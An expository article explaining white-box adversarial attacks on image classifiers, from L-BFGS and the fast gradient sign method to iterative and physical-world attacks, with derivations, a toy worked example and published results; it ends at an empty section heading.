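# White-box attacks on image classifiers, from the fast gradient sign method to DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

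## Adversarial examples and the white-box attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The best-known examples are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and made barely visible changes to them. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich".

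Some researchers study adversarial examples because a real attacker might profit from the error. Others use attacks to measure how robust a model is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case may find one quickly. In either case, a weak search makes a fragile model look robust, and researchers in this field have made that mistake many times.

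The strongest searches for adversarial examples are usually white-box attacks, which can use the model's architecture, parameters and gradients.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an image x, here a list of n pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one of k labels. A neural network first computes one score per class, Z₁(x) to Zₖ(x). These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

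pᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The label C(x) is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie.

The standard measure of how wrong a classifier's output is during training is the cross-entropy loss, J(θ, x, y) = −ln p(y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the input image, y is the correct label and p(y) is the probability the network gives to y. The loss is near zero when p(y) is close to 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. Training computes how J changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce J. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how J changes with each pixel value instead. These derivatives form the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which has one entry per pixel value. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying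 the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. A diagram in *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) shows derivatives branching off to the weights at each layer while the main line continues to the input.

A classifier with two inputs and no hidden layers illustrates the difference, and every attack described later can be tried on it by hand. Its label is the sign of f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂. At the input (0.6, 0.2), f = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the label is positive. In the notation above, f is the logit of the positive class, and the other logit is fixed at 0. The softmax then gives the positive class a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.16, −0.05) with respect to the weights (3, −4) and about (−0.81, 1.08) with respect to the input. An attacker can therefore increase the loss by lowering x₁ and raising x₂.

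Experiments mostly use three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes.

### Two ways to pose the attack

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. "Slightly" needs a measure of the size of δ, and the literature mostly uses three, all known as Lp norms:

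- L0, written ‖δ‖₀, counts the pixels that changed.
- L2, written ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length of δ: the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- L∞, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one value.

On the toy classifier, δ = (−0.3, 0.4) has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.5 and an L∞ size of 0.4. It moves the input to (0.3, 0.6), where f = −1.5, so the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three norms matches human perception exactly, but they used all three, largely because earlier attacks and defences had.

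With a norm in hand, an attacker can pose either of two problems. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε, the budget, and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

In both problems, every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1 so that it remains a valid image. Both are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label t, so the attacker minimises J(θ, x + δ, t) in the first problem or requires C(x + δ) = t in the second.

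Fixed-budget attacks yield robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε, while minimum-norm attacks yield a distance for each image, which evaluators then average. An exact minimum distance would also show, for every ε, whether an error exists within the budget. In the fixed-budget problem, the loss is only a proxy for misclassification. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong label, since the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability, and a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct one. Between these values the label can be right or wrong, so the highest-loss input a search can reach may be classified correctly even when a lower-loss input within its reach is misclassified.

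### What the white-box assumption grants, and what it omits

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and every parameter, and can therefore compute any gradient. The attacker also knows how any defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret only if, like an encryption key, it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the model. The defender can therefore keep random noise secret if it is drawn anew for each image, but not a fixed vector added to every output, because anyone can recover that vector by subtraction.

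Evaluators assume a white-box attacker for several reasons. The oldest is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Secrecy also seems to protect little in practice. An attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs and attack that, which is why Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption realistic as well as conservative. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attackers also tend to fail against black-box attackers, who cannot see the parameters. The white-box assumption is also convenient. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes it as the most common setting in robustness research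 and links its spread to the practice of publishing defences and models openly.

A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists attackers who know less. This holds for the best possible white-box attack, but not necessarily for the one an evaluator happened to run. Capping the attacker's computing time does not help either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of two defences that are equally robust even though one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten.

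The white-box assumption ignores some limits that real attackers face. Many can send only a limited number of queries before someone notices, while a white-box attacker needs none. The small-norm rule that usually accompanies the assumption also differs from real conditions. It lets the attacker set pixel values directly, but someone who wants to fool a camera has to change a physical object. It also requires the altered image to stay within a small norm ball, the set of images within ε of the original.

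Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that many attackers would accept that last restriction. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a recording of a television screen, so the pirate doesn't need the change to be invisible. Other attackers can choose their starting image, or submit any input that gets the result they want.

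Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-norm setting is a poor match for real threats. They defend it as a well-defined test, and argue that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but a model that survives every small-norm attack may still fail on a cropped image.

### The first gradient-based attacks

Attacks on classifiers predate the popularity of deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues published in 2013 (the online version dates from 2017), introduced gradient-based attacks. The classifiers they attack compute a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative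 for legitimate ones. The attacker minimises g(x) within a distance d_max of the original input by stepping down the gradient and projecting back onto the limit if a step overshoots it. Biggio and colleagues chose this fixed-budget attack, reasoning that a defender can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

They first altered a handwritten 3 from MNIST so that a linear classifier labeled it a 7. Their more serious test used malware in PDF files, where the classifier counted keywords and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period. An attacker who had never seen the model did nearly as well by training a surrogate on only 100 files.

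Neural networks seemed harder to attack because gradient descent stalled after a few steps, where their score was almost flat away from the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones. This let the attack progress again, which showed that much of the apparent robustness had come from the search getting stuck.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while trying to interpret what deep networks had learned. The team looked for the smallest change to an image that would switch a network's prediction from one class to another. They expected the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but the changes were nearly invisible.

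Their problem was the targeted minimum-norm one, with L2 as the measure. A gradient method cannot handle the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. So they moved the condition into the objective as a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The box constraint keeps every pixel within its valid range. The constant c controls how strongly the objective penalises distance from the original image. A small c allows large changes to reach the target label, while a large c keeps the changes so small that the attack fails. An outer search therefore repeats the optimisation with different values of c. The paper describes this as a search for the minimum c that works, but because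 c multiplies the distance in the formula, the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still succeeds.

In the toy classifier, suppose the target is the negative label, so that the loss is ln(1 + exp(f)). At c = 1 the best δ has length 0.48 and lowers f to −1.39, so the attack succeeds but moves the point much further than necessary. At c = 3 the best δ has length 0.12 and leaves f at 0.41, so the attack fails. Repeatedly halving the interval between a value of c that works and one that fails leads to c = 2.5, where the point lands on the boundary at a distance of 0.2. This answer is exact because the loss is convex here, so any local minimum is also global. The loss of a neural network is not generally convex, and Szegedy and colleagues present their results as approximations. Later attacks, particularly Carlini and Wagner's, improved on the penalty.

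Even so, it worked on every sample they tried, across all the networks they studied, with very small changes to the images. For one small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.058, or an L2 length of about 1.6 over 784 pixels. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two levels on the usual 0–255 scale. Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the MNIST network, so adversarial examples are very hard to find by chance.

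The same experiments revealed transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The researchers split the MNIST training set in half, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and tested each network on adversarial examples made for the others. With the smallest perturbations that fooled the first network, its examples fooled the other network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but the network trained on the second half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When the perturbations were enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still fooled the networks less than 3% of the time.

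They also made a first attempt at adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current state. They mixed a pool of these examples into the training data and continually replaced some with new ones. The error on ordinary test digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting. These figures do not measure resistance to attack.

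The L-BFGS attack was slow, which limited its use. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it on a 2015 laptop at more than 4 seconds per image on a small convolutional network for MNIST and more than 50 seconds on a larger one for CIFAR-10. They list no L-BFGS results for ImageNet. At 4 seconds per image, one pass over the MNIST training set would take about 67 hours, and adversarial training needs many passes, with new examples each time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote that adversarial training had not been practical because the L-BFGS attack required so much computation. Their own one-step attack took only milliseconds.

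### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Suppose an attack on the toy classifier returns δ = (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The nearest error is then at most 0.5 away, but it could be closer, and the L-BFGS search did find one at 0.2. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness. Likewise, if an attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy at some ε, its true robust accuracy there is at most 60%. A better attack can lower that figure, but failed attacks, however many, cannot prove a lower bound.

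A lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation requires a proof. For the toy classifier, the weight vector (3, −4) has length 5, so a perturbation δ can change f by at most 5‖δ‖₂. Reducing f from 1 to 0 therefore requires a perturbation of length at least 0.2. This equals the upper bound, so 0.2 is the minimum.

Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a perturbation and noted that the bounds multiply through the network. Small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial example exists nearby. The bounds for the eight layers of weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000, so the guarantee covers only perturbations far too small to matter. Large bounds do not show that the network is fragile, because they leave a wide range of perturbation sizes at which attacks have not found an adversarial example and the proof cannot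 rule one out.

On a small enough network, it is possible to find the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units and used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. They started from the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and used binary search to narrow down the minimum. Under L∞, the proof finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, with an average gap per case of about 12%. In some cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, because gradient descent had settled in the wrong local minimum. The 12% may also understate the gap across all 90 cases, since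 the cases where the proof finished had smaller distances than average and the true minimum for the rest is unknown.

Proving exactly how robust a network is is an NP-complete problem, and in 2017 the tools could handle only networks with a few hundred units. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best certified methods, which build a network so that a proof is feasible, could guarantee a small amount of robustness even on ImageNet. The best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher, but those estimates came from attacks and so were upper bounds on the true robustness.

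## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This takes one pass forwards through the network and one pass back, whereas the L-BFGS attack needs many.

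### Deriving the step

The formula is the exact solution to a simplified version of the fixed-budget problem. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ at the original image. For a small δ, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the other entries, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. Setting δᵢ to ε if gᵢ is positive and to −ε if gᵢ is negative gives the largest value, ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel gives the sign step, which raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Clipping the perturbed image so that pixels stay between 0 and 1 still solves the linearised problem exactly, because that limit also applies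 to each pixel separately.

An L2 budget ties the entries together, since a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The L2 step raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂. It changes sensitive pixels more than insensitive ones, whereas the sign step changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, however small the gradient. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives a single formula for all Lp budgets that has both steps as special cases. When the budget caps the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the attacker puts the entire change on the pixel with the largest gradient.

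Both steps maximise the linearised loss exactly, but they can fall short of the true loss's maximum. A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that this shortfall is of order ε², so halving ε cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter. Its size also depends on how sharply the loss curves, which varies between networks.

In the targeted form, the attacker steps down the gradient of the loss for the target label t:

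δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe a common version in which t is the class with the lowest score.

### A worked example

The toy classifier has f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, and f = 1 at the input (0.6, 0.2). The gradient of the loss there is about (−0.81, 1.08), so its sign is (−1, 1). The attack therefore subtracts ε from x₁ and adds ε to x₂, which lowers f by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. With ε = 0.1, f falls to 0.3 and the attack fails. With ε = 0.15, the input moves to (0.45, 0.35), f falls to −0.05 and the label changes. The targeted form gives the same step here because there are only two classes, but the two forms can differ when there are more.

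For ε = 0.15, the linear approximation predicts a loss of about 0.60, below the boundary value of ln 2 (about 0.69). The actual loss is higher, at 0.72, because the cross-entropy curves upwards even when f is linear. The step is still the best one available, since with two classes and a linear f, lowering f as far as possible also raises the loss as far as possible.

Under an L2 budget, the normalised gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the step lowers f by 5ε. The step reaches the boundary at ε = 0.2, the minimum distance found earlier. The sign step with ε = 0.15 is slightly longer, with an L2 length of 0.21, but it changes no value by more than 0.15.

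An attacker using FGSM has to choose ε in advance. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which documents a standard software library for attacks, explains that a larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to see. FGSM does not look for the smallest change that works. On the toy classifier, any ε above 1/7, or about 0.143, is enough, but an attacker who chose 0.5 would still apply the full 0.5. Trying several values of ε would find the smallest change along one line, but a network may misclassify a closer image in another direction. FGSM also uses only the gradient at the original image, so if the slope changes along the way, the step may miss a misclassified image well within ε of the original.

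### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack mainly on maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They also tested a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, which is linear apart from the softmax.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
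| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The budgets are not directly comparable. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range. If no pixel needs clipping, a step of that size has an L2 length of 7, compared with an average of about 1.6 for the L-BFGS attack on a small MNIST network. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the large budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 on that dataset is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

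In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a much smaller change of ε = 0.007 to a photograph changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, gave it. That is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

Averaging several models did not help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient, and 87.9% when it used only one member's.

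### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks are too linear, and presented the success of FGSM as evidence. Researchers had previously speculated that extreme non-linearity was the cause.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" begins its argument with the precision of images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so differences that small should not change a classifier's label.

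"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" then considers a linear score w·x with n inputs. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the sign step gives every term of that sum the same sign. If the average absolute weight is m, the total change is εmn. The toy classifier has m = 3.5 and n = 2, which gives the 7ε above. The limit on each pixel's change doesn't depend on n, but the change in the score grows with n. With 784 inputs and the same average weight, the score would move by 2,744ε, and a score that started at 1 would reach zero at an ε of about 0.0004. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because most of its contributions cancel out.

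The next premise is that neural networks behave almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers favor near-linear networks because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Even S-shaped sigmoid units usually operate where their curve is nearly straight. If all this is right, a single step along the gradient's sign should be enough to fool a deep network.

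The high error rates fit that prediction, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a successful step shows only that the loss rises far enough along one line, which can also happen on a curved surface. Goodfellow and colleagues had more direct evidence from one MNIST digit. They plotted the maxout network's logits as ε varied and got conspicuously straight segments, with the wrong labels stable over a wide range of ε.

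The theory could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, they should make similar mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs near a stored centre. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. When attacked directly, the RBF network had an error rate of 55.4%, but it also had lower confidence in its mistakes than the other networks, averaging only 1.2%.

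### Objections and replies

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the inference that a perturbation has a large effect because the image has many inputs. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score w·x grows in proportion to n, just as the perturbation's effect does, and their ratio stays the same. In the example with 784 inputs, the score would not have stayed at 1.

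They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The attack needed a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to get 99% of the test digits misclassified. Both are root-mean-square changes of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 50 times as many inputs made the classifier no easier to fool.

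Whether the objection holds for networks depends on the signs of the terms in w·x. The score grows with n if the weights match the pattern in the image, because the terms add up, but only with √n if the signs are unrelated, because most of the terms cancel. The terms of the attack never cancel, so when the signs are unrelated, its effect relative to the score grows with √n. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use this cancellation to prove that ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The network's gradient barely changes in a large region around a typical input, provided the number of layers is fixed and none is too narrow, so one gradient step flips the sign of the output. The step's length relative to the input shrinks as 1/√n. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) had proved the two-layer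 case in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

These theorems support the linear explanation, but only for untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. They also prove that a random network with enough layers computes an almost constant function, so it has no adversarial examples.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a unit's initial weights usually shrink as 1/√n as its number of inputs n grows, so εmn grows with √n rather than n. To test this on trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to up to 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same, but the L1 norm of the loss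 gradient grew with √n and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, at high enough strength, removed it.

This result is the opposite of Tanay and Griffin's, although copied pixels add no information that could make the task harder. The likely reason is that their linear classifier had learned weights resembling the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, so the terms of its score added up instead of cancelling. If so, a large number of inputs harms a classifier only when its weights are poorly matched to the images.

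Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They made 100-by-100-pixel images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. This disproves the claim that linear behaviour with many input dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, at least if the claim covers every dataset.

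They also doubt that the linear classifiers' failures on MNIST are the same phenomenon as GoogLeNet's. The MNIST perturbations are easy to see and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while the one that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed separately.

Their alternative explanation is that images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible inputs. A decision boundary can separate the classes within that region and still lie very close to it, tilted along directions in which real images hardly vary. This tilting barely reduces accuracy. In one calculation, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction then changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. In their experiments, stronger regularisation,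 which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) poses a more direct challenge by testing whether networks are close to linear in the direction FGSM takes. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the paper's algorithm finds every point at which a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. The paper compares the line from an image to its FGSM example with a line of the same length in a random direction. For ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as the random one. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the network was usually, but not always, less linear along the FGSM line.

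Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the theory would still hold if the two images lay on different pieces, as long as neighbouring pieces had similar slopes. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the FGSM line and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

That result is strong evidence against the premise that networks are nearly linear at these distances, but it is less clear how much it helps explain why the step works. FGSM depends only on the slope in the direction of the step, and most of the gradient, which has one entry per pixel, can change without affecting that slope.

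Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested whether a single step is enough by attacking a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, while an attack that took 20 smaller steps within the same budget reduced it to 0.2%. After further training on adversarial examples, the network's accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under the 20-step attack.

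The gap narrowed because the extra training had made the loss much closer to linear, which does not fit well with the theory that linearity makes networks vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the same pattern, finding up to five times fewer linear pieces in robustly trained networks. To test whether the flatter loss was a cause of robustness or a by-product, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network without adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy under the 20-step attack was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Low curvature therefore seems to provide much of the robustness. A loss that curves upward reaches the decision boundary at a smaller perturbation than a straight one with the same initial slope.

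The two sides are partly describing different distances from the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with several different defences, using a budget of 0.005, about a third of the 4/255 above. At that distance, the average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence it had. The linear approximation is bound to be more accurate close to the image. Their result also suggests that steepness explains the networks' vulnerability better than linearity does. A linear function is robust if it changes slowly relative to how far its value must fall to change the classification, as in the classifier that separates black from white half-images.

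Why adversarial examples exist remains unsettled. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that linearity alone may not explain the loss of accuracy, and that linearity had a stronger effect when combined with the requirement that a classifier's probabilities sum to one. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), which also calls the question open, describes a different kind of explanation, in which networks rely on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. The derivation of the sign step requires only a gradient, so it does not depend on which explanation is correct.

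### Training on FGSM examples

For adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They recomputed the perturbation throughout training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that computing such perturbations roughly doubles the cost of training.

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% error over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it.

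Adversarial training had a much larger effect on attacked digits, cutting the error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error at 86.2% when ε was randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and at 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

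The 17.9% figure, which comes from testing the network with the same attack it had trained on, means that robust accuracy at this budget is at most 82.1%. FGSM examples made for the original network were slightly more effective, fooling the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. A white-box attacker can use those examples too, which lowers the upper bound to 80.4%. It is odd that examples made for a different network worked better than examples made for the network under attack.

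Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen. Training on single-step examples rewards a low loss at the one point that the step reaches. A network can achieve this either by being robust, with a low loss everywhere within the budget, or by bending the loss sharply close to each training image, so that the gradient there points away from the adversarial examples. In the second case, the attack becomes less effective even though the adversarial examples remain. Tramèr and colleagues found this in several MNIST networks trained on single-step examples, although randomly blanking out input pixels during training prevented it in some cases. The difference between 17.9% and 19.6% is too small to show that it happened to Goodfellow and colleagues' network, but the FGSM error rate alone cannot rule it out.

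According to *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), networks trained on FGSM examples were vulnerable to multi-step attacks. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), an MNIST network trained for 50 epochs (passes over the training data) with a newer FGSM-based method showed "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

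MNIST makes robustness to small L∞ changes unusually easy to achieve. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white produces similarly robust models without adversarial training. A change of at most 0.25 leaves a black pixel below 0.5 and a white one above it, so rounding removes the perturbation. An attacker with an L0 budget can turn a few pixels from black to white, which rounding does not undo.

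## Iterative attacks within a fixed budget

An iterative attack replaces the single sign step with many smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can adjust as the gradient changes. The budget stays the same, but the attack takes more computation as the number of steps grows.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the sign step with a small step size α and clipped the image after every step:

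x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. This keeps the image inside the ε-box, the set of images whose values all lie within ε of the original's. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1/255, one brightness level of an 8-bit image. With a budget of 16/255, they ran 20 steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the box.

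They also introduced a targeted version for ImageNet, where many classes are nearly alike and an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The iterative least-likely-class method picks the class t that the network considers least probable for the original image, and steps down the loss for that class:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, t)))

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. A single sign step halved the accuracy even at a budget of 2/255. Larger budgets hardly helped until 32/255, and beyond that the noise began to obscure the image for people too. The basic iterative method did better than the single step at budgets below 48/255. The least-likely-class method made the network mislabel most images even at fairly small budgets. Its success is surprising,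 since its goal is harder, and suggests that the choice of loss matters.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed. For each attack and budget, they printed 102 images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and cropped the photographs automatically. The attacks did not account for the printing or photography. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at a budget of 16/255.

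| Attack | Digital image | Photograph | Photograph, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

Accuracy on photographs of unaltered images from the randomly chosen sets was between 71% and 80%. The single-step images worked as well when printed and photographed as they did in digital form, while the iterative ones lost much of their effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

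The last column includes only images whose digital adversarial version fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. When these images were printed, the single-step attack was more successful than on randomly chosen images but both iterative attacks were less successful, so high confidence on the digital version did not reliably predict success in print.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with attacks that computed the loss from the classifier's output on the photographed image. Both single-step and iterative attacks then reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, with budgets of 16/255 or less, so the weakness was not inherent in taking many steps.

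### Projected gradient descent

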